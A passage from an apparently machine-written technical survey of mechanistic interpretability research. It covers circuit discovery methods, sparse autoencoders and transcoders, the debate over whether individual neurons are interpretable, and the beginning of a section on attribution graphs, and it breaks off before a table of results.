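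The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from e to e′. Suppose the AND neuron receives (1, 0.5) and outputs 0.5. Replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output by 0.5, but the gradient is 1, so the estimate is a fall of 1. Syed and colleagues found errors like this in a small transformer, where the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. Even so, their method was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients do. In the AND example, this gives the correct fall of 0.5.

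### An average over one family of prompts

The IOI circuit describes what the model does on average over prompts from 15 templates, so it is neither local nor global. Like the average gradient of the AND neuron, it may not describe what happens on any one prompt.

The circuit also reveals little about what its heads do in other text. In IOI, for example, the induction heads help mark the position of a repeated name, but they usually predict the next token by copying. There is somewhat more evidence about the name movers. Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what these heads would output if they attended entirely to a given name, and that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time. This suggests that the heads can copy names generally, but it doesn't show when they will attend to one.

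Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt instead of averaging across prompts. Their method, ACC++, finds the signals that make an attention head attend from one token to another, and it doesn't need contrasting prompts. It uses directions calculated from the head's weights to split what earlier components wrote to the residual stream into separate signals. It then removes the most important signals until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

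They then grouped the IOI circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by whether the first clause had "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the circuits fell into more groups, based on the template's wording. A single IOI circuit for either model therefore mixes several mechanisms.

In GPT-2 small, one of the name movers appears in both groups but receives different signals in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. This cannot work when the correct name comes first, so the head then uses more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had one that passed a statistical test. The details are therefore tentative, but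 the grouping does not depend on the descriptions.

Franco and colleagues also tested mGPT, a multilingual model, on IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same components across languages, but the signals between those components often differed. If you listed only the heads, you would conclude that the model does the task in much the same way in every language.

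### Consistency and specificity

A useful task circuit should be consistent, with most of it recurring across prompts, and specific, so that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They scored units with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the network. For each task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as the circuit for each of 1,000 examples, then built a task circuit from the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

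| | Heads and MLP layers | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is also in the task circuit | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but very few neurons recurred across examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP layers, which probably do general work that any task needs. In a preliminary test on one model, circuits made of learned features behaved much like those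 made of neurons.

It is therefore hard to get a global explanation by collecting task circuits. Large components recur because they do many things, so you learn little about a task from finding one in its circuit. Small units are more informative, but they change from prompt to prompt. The circuit also depends on the scoring method. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

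Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found more separation between tasks. They applied EAP-IG to ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and kept the top 2.5% of edges. The circuits for calculating in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three") were similar. The circuit for spelling out the same expression without calculating it was different, so a task's circuit depended on more than the text of the prompt.

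They also ran each task with only another task's circuit intact, patching all other edges from a contrasting prompt. Arithmetic circuits generally did poorly on purely linguistic tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, and linguistic circuits did poorly on arithmetic. Circuits for parsing sentences and circuits for parsing arithmetic expressions also failed at each other's tasks.

These results are compatible with those of Li and Subramani, who counted components instead of edges, because two tasks can use the same MLP layers but connect them differently. The tests also differ. Li and Subramani removed circuits from a working model, while Kisako and colleagues kept one circuit and disrupted everything else. Removing a layer that every task needs will damage all of them, even if each task also needs connections of its own. Kisako and colleagues warn that a small overlap does not prove independence,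 because a few shared edges may account for much of the circuits' performance.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for multiple circuits for the same task, although people often talk as if each task had only one. They used an optimiser to choose a small set of edges that could do IOI in GPT-2 with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those edges.

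The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each scored the correct name higher than the incorrect one on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. On every other task they tried, Chen and colleagues also found pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. If each edge adds a small amount to the output, a large network has so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets will add up to nearly the same total. Small differences between the totals don't matter as long as the correct name stays ahead.

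This is less surprising when a circuit only has to choose the right one of two names, a fairly weak requirement that many circuits can meet. Chen and colleagues also tried another search method, edge pruning. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to do the task, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The stricter requirement ruled out many alternatives but still didn't lead to a single circuit.

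A circuit that can do a task alone may also do it differently from the full model. Chen and colleagues found a circuit with just three edges that chose the correct name 86.7% of the time. It goes from the input to the first MLP layer, then through one attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as a negative name mover. A plausible explanation is that, with its other inputs set to zero, the head has no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token. It lowers the logit of each name it attends to, and "John" appears twice, so "John" ends up lower than "Mary". If so, the circuit chooses the name that appears less often, whereas in the full model this head makes the correct answer less likely.

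Removing a circuit also does not establish whether the model normally uses it. When Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two large circuits from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the remaining network contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges and the complete second circuit had scored 100% alone. Either the 96 missing edges are crucial, or the rest of the network interferes when they are gone. A faithful circuit is therefore evidence of one way the model's parts can produce a behaviour. To show that the model normally works that way, researchers also have to test the individual steps, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers.

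### Differences between model families

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of a model's attention layers affects how easy its circuits are to find. The study compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In the Pythia models, every attention head has its own keys and values, while in the Qwen2.5 models, groups of heads share them. The keys help determine where a head attends, and the values determine what it copies.

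Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be ablated to destroy 80% of a model's performance. For IOI, it took one head in every Qwen2.5 model and two to five in the Pythia models. For a task that involves copying from a repeated sequence, it took two to six in Qwen2.5, and 22 and 28 in the two Pythia models that could do the task. The heads important for recalling facts were more stable in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. In the largest Pythia model, it took four heads for the full set of facts the model knew, but 93 for a smaller set of easier facts that all three Pythia models knew.

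The two families also differ in training data and tokenizers, and Venkatesh used different prompt formats for the factual questions. The study therefore cannot show that shared keys and values caused the difference. A concentrated circuit also may not be specific to its task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first attention layer. Ablating a head that early might disrupt nearly everything the model does, and Venkatesh did not test whether the damage was limited to the task.

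### A vocabulary of reusable circuits

*Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* (He et al., 2025) looks for parts of a model that many tasks share. It proposes a vocabulary of "modular circuits", which are small groups of connected components whose interpretations do not depend on the task. Someone studying a new task could then look up the parts already in the vocabulary instead of interpreting every component again. The paper sets out criteria for a good vocabulary and introduces a method, ModCirc, to find one.

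If a module did the same thing wherever it was active, its entry would be a global explanation of a small part of the model. Earlier work cited by Li and Subramani gives some reason to hope for this, since 78% of the attention heads in an IOI circuit also appeared in the circuit for a task about coloured objects. But finding the same components in two circuits does not show that they do the same thing in both. In Li and Subramani's experiments, even addition and science questions shared many components. Franco and colleagues found that, within a single task, one name mover relied on different signals when the order of two names changed.

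A vocabulary of modules is therefore broader than a task circuit, but to show that each module is global, researchers would have to check it on ordinary text as well as on the tasks they used to find it. Even a perfect vocabulary would not fully explain the model, because you would still need to know when the model uses each module and how the modules combine. That depends on attention patterns, which change with every prompt.

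### Using agents to explain circuits

Automated methods can find a circuit, but someone still has to work out what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this. It uses 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, so the correct explanation is available for all 163 components. The agent, HyVE, examines a component's activations, proposes an explanation of what it does, and writes code to test that explanation by ablation or patching. If the test fails, HyVE tries another explanation.

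HyVE classified components best with Claude Sonnet 4.6, putting 79% of them in the correct one of five categories. It identified the overall task best with Gemini 3.1 Pro, describing it correctly for 83% of the circuits. Describing the components in detail was harder, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. The three strongest models usually proposed explanations that fit their observations but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests in a sample that people checked, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

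Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly and two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it assumed that a component whose activations matched the answer also caused it. An agent can produce a convincing explanation without a causal test, so it matters whether the agent ran one. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the small circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, it intervened on the model in only 15 cases.

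Well-known circuits make poor tests of such agents because the underlying model may already remember them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with published ones for six circuits. The agent seemed to do well, but Claude could also list the heads in the IOI circuit and their jobs from memory, without any experiments. The agent did use its experimental results as well, because it did much worse when Haklay and colleagues scrambled most of them.

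Some disagreements came from problems with the published explanation. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token head" because of its role in IOI. The agent's experiments did not consistently support that label, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text. It attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

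## Choosing between neurons and learned features

The label "previous token head" fit a head in Pythia-160M on one task but not on ordinary text. Researchers can't build a global description from parts whose meaning changes with the input. A statement such as "this unit activates that one" holds for every input only if both units mean the same thing on every input, so researchers have to choose their units before they can describe how the units interact.

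Researchers can use the neurons a model already has, or features that a second network learns to extract from the model's activations. For several years most of the field preferred learned features, because neurons looked too polysemantic to work with. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Let x be a vector of activations, such as the residual stream at one token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the encoder as

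f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where g is traditionally ReLU. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and there are many more features than entries in x (eight times as many in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used). The decoder then tries to reconstruct x:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the classic version, training minimises

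‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The user sets the balance between them by choosing λ. The columns of W_dec must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the columns. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

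The pentagon of five features in two dimensions from the toy model of superposition shows how an SAE can separate overlapping features. When one feature is fully active, it registers at 1 on its own direction, 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. An encoder bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets the other four values to zero, and the encoder can scale up the active feature's remaining value.

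This fails if two non-neighbouring features are both fully active. Their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly at the feature between them. The SAE decodes this vector as that one feature, weakly active, because its training penalizes one active feature less than two. No method could detect the mistake from the vector alone, so the SAE depends on such coincidences being rare.

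A transcoder has the same kind of encoder, decoder and penalty as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, so the error becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². This makes it a sparse substitute for a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes the information present at one point in the model. Cross-layer transcoders, which researchers use to trace whole computations, also write to all later layers.

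### One dictionary, many labels

The SAE's weights don't change after training. Each feature has the same direction and bias on every prompt, so its activation is a fixed function of x, as a neuron's is. In this sense an SAE is global.

A feature's label is less reliable. Usually a language model reads some passages on which the feature was active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model can then score the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in other text. Because the label is a hypothesis based on a sample, it can be wrong about kinds of text that the sample left out. The SAE's training text also limits the dictionary, since nothing in training would lead the SAE to learn a feature for something that text doesn't contain.

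EleutherAI, a group that develops automated labelling, has described a demanding way to check labels. A language model reads the labels and estimates how active each feature should be, and these estimates replace the output of the SAE's encoder. If the labels were complete, the original model would behave almost exactly as before. In the limit, one could rewrite the entire model in terms of interpretable features and operations. The researchers note that the SAE does not perfectly reconstruct the activations, which is an obstacle even before any problem with the labels.

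The average label score over a random sample of features can mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that it gives a rare feature as much weight as one that is active all the time, so a dictionary of features can score well even if its most frequently active ones make no sense. They tried weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

A convincing label also doesn't show that a neuron or feature represents anything meaningful the network learned in training. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to a brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and standard statistics found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs. They note that SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random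 weights, the same problem Adebayo and colleagues found in saliency maps.

Even a real feature with a sensible label may not activate on everything the label describes. Suppose a dictionary contains one feature for dogs and another for poodles. When the text mentions a poodle, the SAE can reduce the sparsity penalty by activating only the poodle feature, whose direction can include the information that a poodle is a dog. The dog feature then activates only for dogs that aren't poodles. Researchers call this absorption. It is a particular problem for global interpretability because you would have to know the exceptions to apply the label to a new prompt.

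### What the reconstruction loses

To measure how much an SAE leaves out, researchers replace x with x̂ inside the model and see how much worse it gets at predicting text. A popular score is the "loss recovered":

1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_ablated − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, a measure of its prediction error, L_SAE is the loss with the SAE inserted, and L_ablated is the loss when x is set to zero. If these are 2, 3 and 13, the score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. A poor SAE can still get a high score, because deleting the residual stream halfway through a model ruins its predictions, and almost anything looks good in comparison.

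*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) proposed asking instead how much training compute a new model would need to reach the same loss. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a rise from 2 to 3 corresponds to a much smaller training run. By this measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth, for an OpenAI dictionary with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. These figures are extrapolated from scaling curves and cover the damage from only one SAE at one layer, while studying a circuit requires several.

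Leo Gao, who researches SAEs, basically agreed, but replied that reconstruction is only one measure of quality and that how well people can explain the features also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find, and that nobody really knew how to evaluate SAEs.

Gao's point matters because a good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four leading types of SAE on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Evidently, many different dictionaries can account for the same activations. For a real model, nobody has a list of the true features, and one may not exist.

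### Results on practical tasks

Because there are no known correct answers to check SAEs against, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a task unrelated to interpretability, detecting prompts whose writer wants help causing harm. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations x with labelled examples. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Many prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals, and the test used jailbreaks absent from training.

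The linear probes did better than the SAE features on the new datasets, where they were nearly perfect. The test should have favored the SAEs, because a classifier that used only a few features ought to ignore accidental patterns in the training prompts if those features matched the concepts in the model. No single SAE feature could fit the training prompts. A classifier that used about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the other datasets. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the reconstruction x̂ did worse than one that used x, so the SAE had probably discarded some relevant information.

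Smith and colleagues could not tell why this happened. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE worked as intended and the probe combined many concepts, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. The SAEs did help them notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which they then corrected. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental correlations and bad data. Given several negative results of this kind, the Google DeepMind team decided to put less effort into basic SAE research for now.

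One reply is that these experiments tested the wrong skill. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be worse than other tools for acting on known concepts, yet especially good at discovering unknown ones. An SAE can find a concept without anyone naming it or labeling examples of it, both of which a linear probe requires.

This is a good reason to keep using SAEs for exploration, and it fits global interpretability, since nobody could list in advance every concept a language model uses. It is a weaker reason if the goal is a complete description, because a dictionary that drops information about harmful intent is incomplete. However, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues, says that future SAEs may be useful even if current ones are not. Smith and colleagues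 pointed to Matryoshka SAEs, a variant that seemed to reduce absorption substantially.

### The case for neurons

Bushnaq observed that anyone who only wants a perfect reconstruction can use the network's own neurons. Neurons leave no error term and require no extra training, but the longstanding objection was that people couldn't interpret them.

In October 2026, Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which helped convince the field that neurons were polysemantic. The essay, which Cammarata calls an informal working hypothesis, attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization". In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't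 contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that its meanings were unrelated.

The estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation in such models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

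An automated labelling project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. But the 1.7% and the 90% come from different models and ways of counting, so their difference does not measure how much more interpretable neurons have become. A careful investigator can judge that a neuron has one main function even when its label predicts its activations badly.

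Cammarata also retrained the vision model InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the retrained version. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would lead one to expect neurons that respond to more unrelated things.

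According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the *Zoom In* neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape common to both. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata knows of no other published example, and says that no later neuron reads that combination.

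This would remove some of the best-known evidence for superposition in real networks, but polysemanticity and superposition are separate questions. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the features are at right angles but do not line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 1) for one feature and (1, −1) for another. Both neurons respond to both features, but the two features fit in two dimensions without interfering. Conversely, even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the neurons' outputs would still overlap in the narrow residual stream.

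### Testing neurons on a larger scale

Cammarata and four colleagues published a more systematic study the following month. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

They first asked how many neurons the model needs at a time. At each token in each layer, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

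They then looked at what each neuron does when it matters. For many of its activations, they traced which earlier components drove the neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes", or roles that the neuron plays. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. Some were truly polysemantic, such as one that normally concerns Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

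Finally, AI agents investigated the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. One description concerns a neuron that is active on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth inequality. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
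- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, where the real activation was strong. Inserting the estimates undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be undone.
- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

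Simulation is the most informative of these tests, because a wrong estimate affects the model's output. Detection against random text is fairly easy, since a neuron for "the 1%" will rarely be active in a random passage. Passages about taxes or other percentages would make a harder test. Input synthesis shows that the description captures something that strongly activates the neuron, but not what else might, so the Colorado neuron could pass without anyone learning that it also responds to tornadoes.

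Tigges and colleagues also included random-direction baselines in their circuit analysis. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, and running the same analysis on it shows how orderly any unit would look. This is the right kind of control for claims about neurons. However, the headline figures for the descriptions use other comparisons, so by themselves they don't show how much better a neuron is than a random direction.

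### Other evidence about neurons

Arora and colleagues had already found that neurons could work about as well as SAE features in circuits. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. When they used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. After they switched from integrated gradients to RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, roughly the same number as with SAE features.

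That makes neurons an efficient unit for a task circuit, but it doesn't show that a neuron has the same meaning across tasks. In Li and Subramani's experiments, few neurons recurred even across examples of the same task.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approach polysemanticity by looking at the fixed vector that a neuron writes to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that is active both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output vector promotes the word "John" in both cases. An earlier automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention "John".

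In the samples studied, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This doesn't show whether the same neuron adds different concepts on different prompts. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a description that doesn't depend on context.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had also performed worse than trained classifiers, so this weakness is not specific to SAEs. But adjusting neurons steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

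Some evidence counts against using neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. This shows that networks don't always have clean neurons, but it may not apply to current language models, because AlexNet is old and Cammarata argues that newer architectures have cleaner neurons.

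### Criticism of the new claims

Cammarata's essay was received enthusiastically, but Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The study by Tigges and colleagues partly addresses Potts's objection because it replaced informal audits with measurements. It does less to address Hilton's point, because researchers can know the main function of 90% of neurons without knowing how billions of connections combine to produce a model's behaviour.

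A more specific criticism, about sparsity, comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which repeated that test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons at each token but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the other families, the number rose between 1.4-fold and 6-fold.

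The result for the Qwen model also depends on whether the count includes its "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. Explaining a prediction by reading its neurons therefore means reading many of them, and more in larger models, though this doesn't show that the neurons are uninterpretable.

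The router may make neurons look cleaner as well. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

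testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the conclusions depend on the text the researchers used, since a description that works on familiar text may fail on other kinds. The post suggests testing on gibberish, on strange tokens known to cause odd behaviour, on jailbreaks, on system prompts, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is the difference between a broad average and a global claim, and it applies to SAE labels just as much.

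### Weak activations

Many of these results depend on how strong an activation must be to count, as Cammarata acknowledges. When weak activations are included, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and his associates, and a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata finds that these additional subjects are usually related to the neuron's main one, and advises against treating any single percentage as precise.

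| Result | Dependence on weak activations |
|---|---|
| 90% of poles have one main job (Cammarata) | Including weaker activations adds more, mostly related, meanings |
| Loss rises 2.9% without the weakest 92.2% of expert activations (Tigges and colleagues) | The cut-off is part of the result: a stricter limit on the loss would mean keeping more neurons |
| 95% accuracy in detection (Tigges and colleagues) | Someone has to decide what counts as active |
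| 73% of damage undone by simulation (Tigges and colleagues) | Covers only strong activations |
| Synthetic text exceeds the corpus maximum (Tigges and colleagues) | Concerns only the strongest activations |
| About 200 neurons suffice for verb agreement (Arora and colleagues) | No threshold on activation, but a cut-off on attribution scores |

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they are noise, but there are so many that their combined effect may matter. A 2.9% rise in loss is not obviously small. If loss fell with the 0.05 power of compute, for example, that rise would be equivalent to losing about 44% of the training compute. This is still much better than Bushnaq's estimates for SAEs, even though Tigges and colleagues removed activations in every layer and Bushnaq considered one SAE at a time. However, the models and dates differ, and 320 neurons per layer is a lot to read.

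The sparsity penalty in an SAE also creates a threshold. If a feature's true value is a, the estimate f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates every feature and omits the weakest ones. Switching from neurons to features moves weak activations into the reconstruction error without explaining them. Smith and colleagues also noticed that small activations of SAE features often seemed impossible to interpret.

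### What would settle the dispute

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different things about a neuron with several meanings. If superposition is right, the network packs unrelated meanings together just because they don't interfere, so knowing one would barely help someone guess the others. If the meanings grew out of each other, as recursive generalization holds, they should be related. Researchers could test this by giving a judge one meaning of a neuron and asking which of several other meanings belongs to the same neuron, with the wrong options taken from other neurons. If the packing is arbitrary, the judge should score close to chance. The wrong options are essential because anyone who already knows that two things share a neuron can usually think of a connection, such as a V shape.

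To choose a unit for global descriptions, researchers would need to compare neurons, SAE or transcoder features, and random directions in the same model. They would write labels using one collection of text, then test them unchanged on other kinds of text, including near misses and the odd inputs that testingthewaters lists. They would need to test weak activations as well as strong ones. They should also repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, to show how much of the apparent meaning comes from the method.

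The last step would be to apply EleutherAI's method to every type of unit. Researchers would replace the real activations of many units at once with estimates based only on the labels, and report the drop in the model's performance as an equivalent loss of training compute. For SAEs and transcoders, the result has to include the reconstruction error, because otherwise it would ignore whatever the dictionary fails to capture. If neurons did clearly better than the alternatives at an equal length of description, there would be little reason to train a dictionary for this purpose. If random directions did about as well, the labels would not justify choosing either neurons or learned features over random directions. inneratom-ai has announced a smaller study, which will check Cammarata's 90% figure by labelling neurons.

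## Tracing the computation on one prompt with attribution graphs

Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in March 2025, shows how learned features interact to produce a single output token on a single prompt. It produces an attribution graph, in which most of the nodes are features active on that prompt and the edges show how much each node contributed to the next. This is the most detailed local method so far for large language models. It needs only one prompt, while most searches for task circuits need a family of contrasting prompts, and its nodes are much finer-grained than whole attention heads. However, each graph covers only that prompt, and it describes a substitute for the model rather than the model itself.

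The central idea appeared about ten months earlier in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, which pointed out that if transcoders replace the MLP layers and the attention patterns stay fixed, the connections between features on a given input are linear. Each feature's contribution can then be calculated exactly, without the kind of approximation that made edge attribution patching inaccurate.

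### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces all of them together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The CLT estimates the output y_ℓ of the MLP in layer ℓ by adding up what the features in that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

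ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

The two terms have the same roles as in an SAE. ‖W_dec,i‖ is the combined length of the vectors that feature i writes, and c is another constant that the researchers choose. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore pushes the CLT less toward underestimating strong features than the classic SAE penalty does.

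Letting each feature write to several layers shortens the graphs, because models often repeat the same information from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. These are the figures for the largest ones:

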